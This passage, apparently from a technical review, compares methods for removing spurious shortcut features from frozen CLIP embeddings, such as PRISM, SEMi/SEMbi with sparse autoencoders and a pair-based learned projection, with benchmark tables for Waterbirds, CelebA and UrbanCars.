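| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-B/16 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
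|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.6 | 25.0 | 39.4 | 78.0 | 61.2 | 76.8 |
| RoboShot | 48.5 | 26.2 | 45.8 | 81.2 | 69.3 | 80.6 |
| PRISM-mini | 47.7 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 78.5 | 60.9 | 72.2 |
| PRISM | 65.7 | 60.3 | 63.4 | 83.5 | 67.9 | 76.3 |
| SEMi (no name) | 52.3 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 61.0 | 79.9 |
| SEMbi (named attribute) | 68.4 | 54.5 | 52.5 | 82.0 | 71.8 | 80.3 |

RoboShot improves every column, though only slightly on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, Guimard and colleagues found that RoboShot caused no loss of average accuracy, while Mertia and colleagues found a 14-point loss with the same CLIP model and code, perhaps because the language model produced different lists. The two groups' results for PRISM on that benchmark are close, at 65.7% and 67.9%. Both gains are a little over half of the 48 points reported in the PRISM paper.

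The PRISM-mini results here are also those of Chuang and colleagues' projection, because both methods used the same attribute prompts and gave identical scores.

### SEM: keeping what is specific to the class

SEMi tries to avoid the naming problem by keeping what is relevant to the class and weakening the rest. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a long list of features, most of them zero, and can turn the list back into an approximate embedding. Guimard and colleagues trained theirs on 8.5 million captions, with 16,384 features. For each class prompt, SEMi works as follows:

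1. A language model writes ten paraphrases of the prompt. SEMi takes the median value $m_j$ of each feature $j$ over these paraphrases.
2. It compares $m_j$ with the feature's values for 328 neutral sentences on varied subjects. The share of sentences with a lower value is the relevance score $S_j$.
3. It moves each feature towards its median over the neutral sentences, $\bar m_j$, and turns the result back into an embedding.

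The new value of the feature is

$$\hat h_j=S_j^2\,m_j+(1-S_j^2)\,\bar m_j$$

If a feature has a value of 0.4 for the class and a neutral median of zero, a relevance of 0.95 reduces the value to 0.36, and a relevance of 0.6 reduces it to 0.14.

SEMi changes only the class prompts, so it would not affect a linear head trained on the image embeddings. With the cosine classifier on UrbanCars, SEMi raises worst-joint accuracy from zero to 61.3%, slightly more than FairerCLIP.

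The reason this works is unclear. A prompt for "waterbird" probably activates features for water more strongly than most neutral sentences do, so SEMi would give those features high relevance and keep them. The paraphrases may account for some of the gain, because they can describe a class better than its name does. One paraphrase of "landbird" is "A depiction of a bird that lives on land". On Waterbirds with ViT-B/16, taking the median of the paraphrases' ordinary CLIP embeddings, with no autoencoder, gives 56.3%, which is better than SEMi. With ViT-L/14, the same method gives only 40.0%, clearly worse than SEMi. Running this comparison on UrbanCars would show whether the gain comes from the paraphrases or the suppression.

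SEMbi uses the same paraphrases, plus 20 captions for each value of a named attribute. A second score, $B_j$, is high if feature $j$ responds strongly to one value, such as "male", but not to neutral sentences or the other values. SEMbi replaces the factor $S_j^2$ with $(1+S_j-B_j)^2$, which amplifies features tied to the class and weakens those tied to the attribute.

Comparing SEMi with SEMbi gives a rough estimate of what a correct name adds. With ViT-L/14, it adds 16 points on Waterbirds and almost 8 on CelebA. With ResNet-50, it adds less than half a point on CelebA and lowers the Waterbirds score by 3 points. SEMbi's formula also differs from SEMi's in that it can amplify features, so the gains may not all come from the name.

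### Learning from pictures that look too similar

The pair-based method of Mertia and colleagues finds shortcuts without text, using pairs of pictures from different classes that the encoder embeds very similarly. A likely reason for the similarity is a shared background or object. In the training set, 18.1% of all 16 million pairs of an urban and a country car share at least one shortcut feature, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs.

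The method first selects these pairs, $\mathcal P$, and a similar number of pairs from the same class with unusually low similarity, $\mathcal Q$. It then learns a matrix $W$, starting from the identity, which changes the similarity of each pair to

$$s_{ij}=\cos(Wx_i,\,Wx_j)$$

The loss pushes the pairs in $\mathcal P$ apart and pulls those in $\mathcal Q$ together, until each pair reaches a margin:

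$$\operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\,s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}})+\operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\,m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})$$

Both the pushing and the pulling matter. In a single run with a linear head, worst-joint accuracy was 83.9% with both, 48.4% with only the pushing and 6.5% with only the pulling.

Over three runs, the method averages 81.2% with either classifier, more than twice the untreated head's score. The linear-head result is more reliable, because the supplement lists a single run of the cosine classifier at 66.1%, far outside the spread of about two points in the main results.

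PRISM's edit is also a matrix applied to frozen CLIP embeddings, so the high score shows that a linear map can suppress both shortcuts while keeping the information about the car. PRISM fails to find such a map from sentences, even when they name the shortcuts correctly. The pair-based method learns its map from training pictures and needs a class label for each one, which zero-shot methods don't.

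The method also needs pictures that break the correlation. If every urban car had an urban background and object, and every country car had country ones, no two pictures from different classes could share a shortcut. On BFFHQ, worst-group accuracy with the linear head rises from 84.0% to 95.9% as the share of such pictures grows from 0.5% to 5%. Choosing the similarity thresholds and margins requires a separate validation set, which in UrbanCars is balanced across all eight groups. A user whose only labelled pictures contain the shortcut would have less information for choosing them.

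Because the method uses no text, it also works with DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone. In a single run, it raised DINOv3's worst-joint accuracy from 80.6% to 83.9%, which amounts to two more pictures classified correctly. Even without the method, a linear head on DINOv3 is about as accurate on the hardest pictures as the best edit of CLIP. A user who can train a linear head may therefore gain as much by changing the encoder as by removing the shortcuts.
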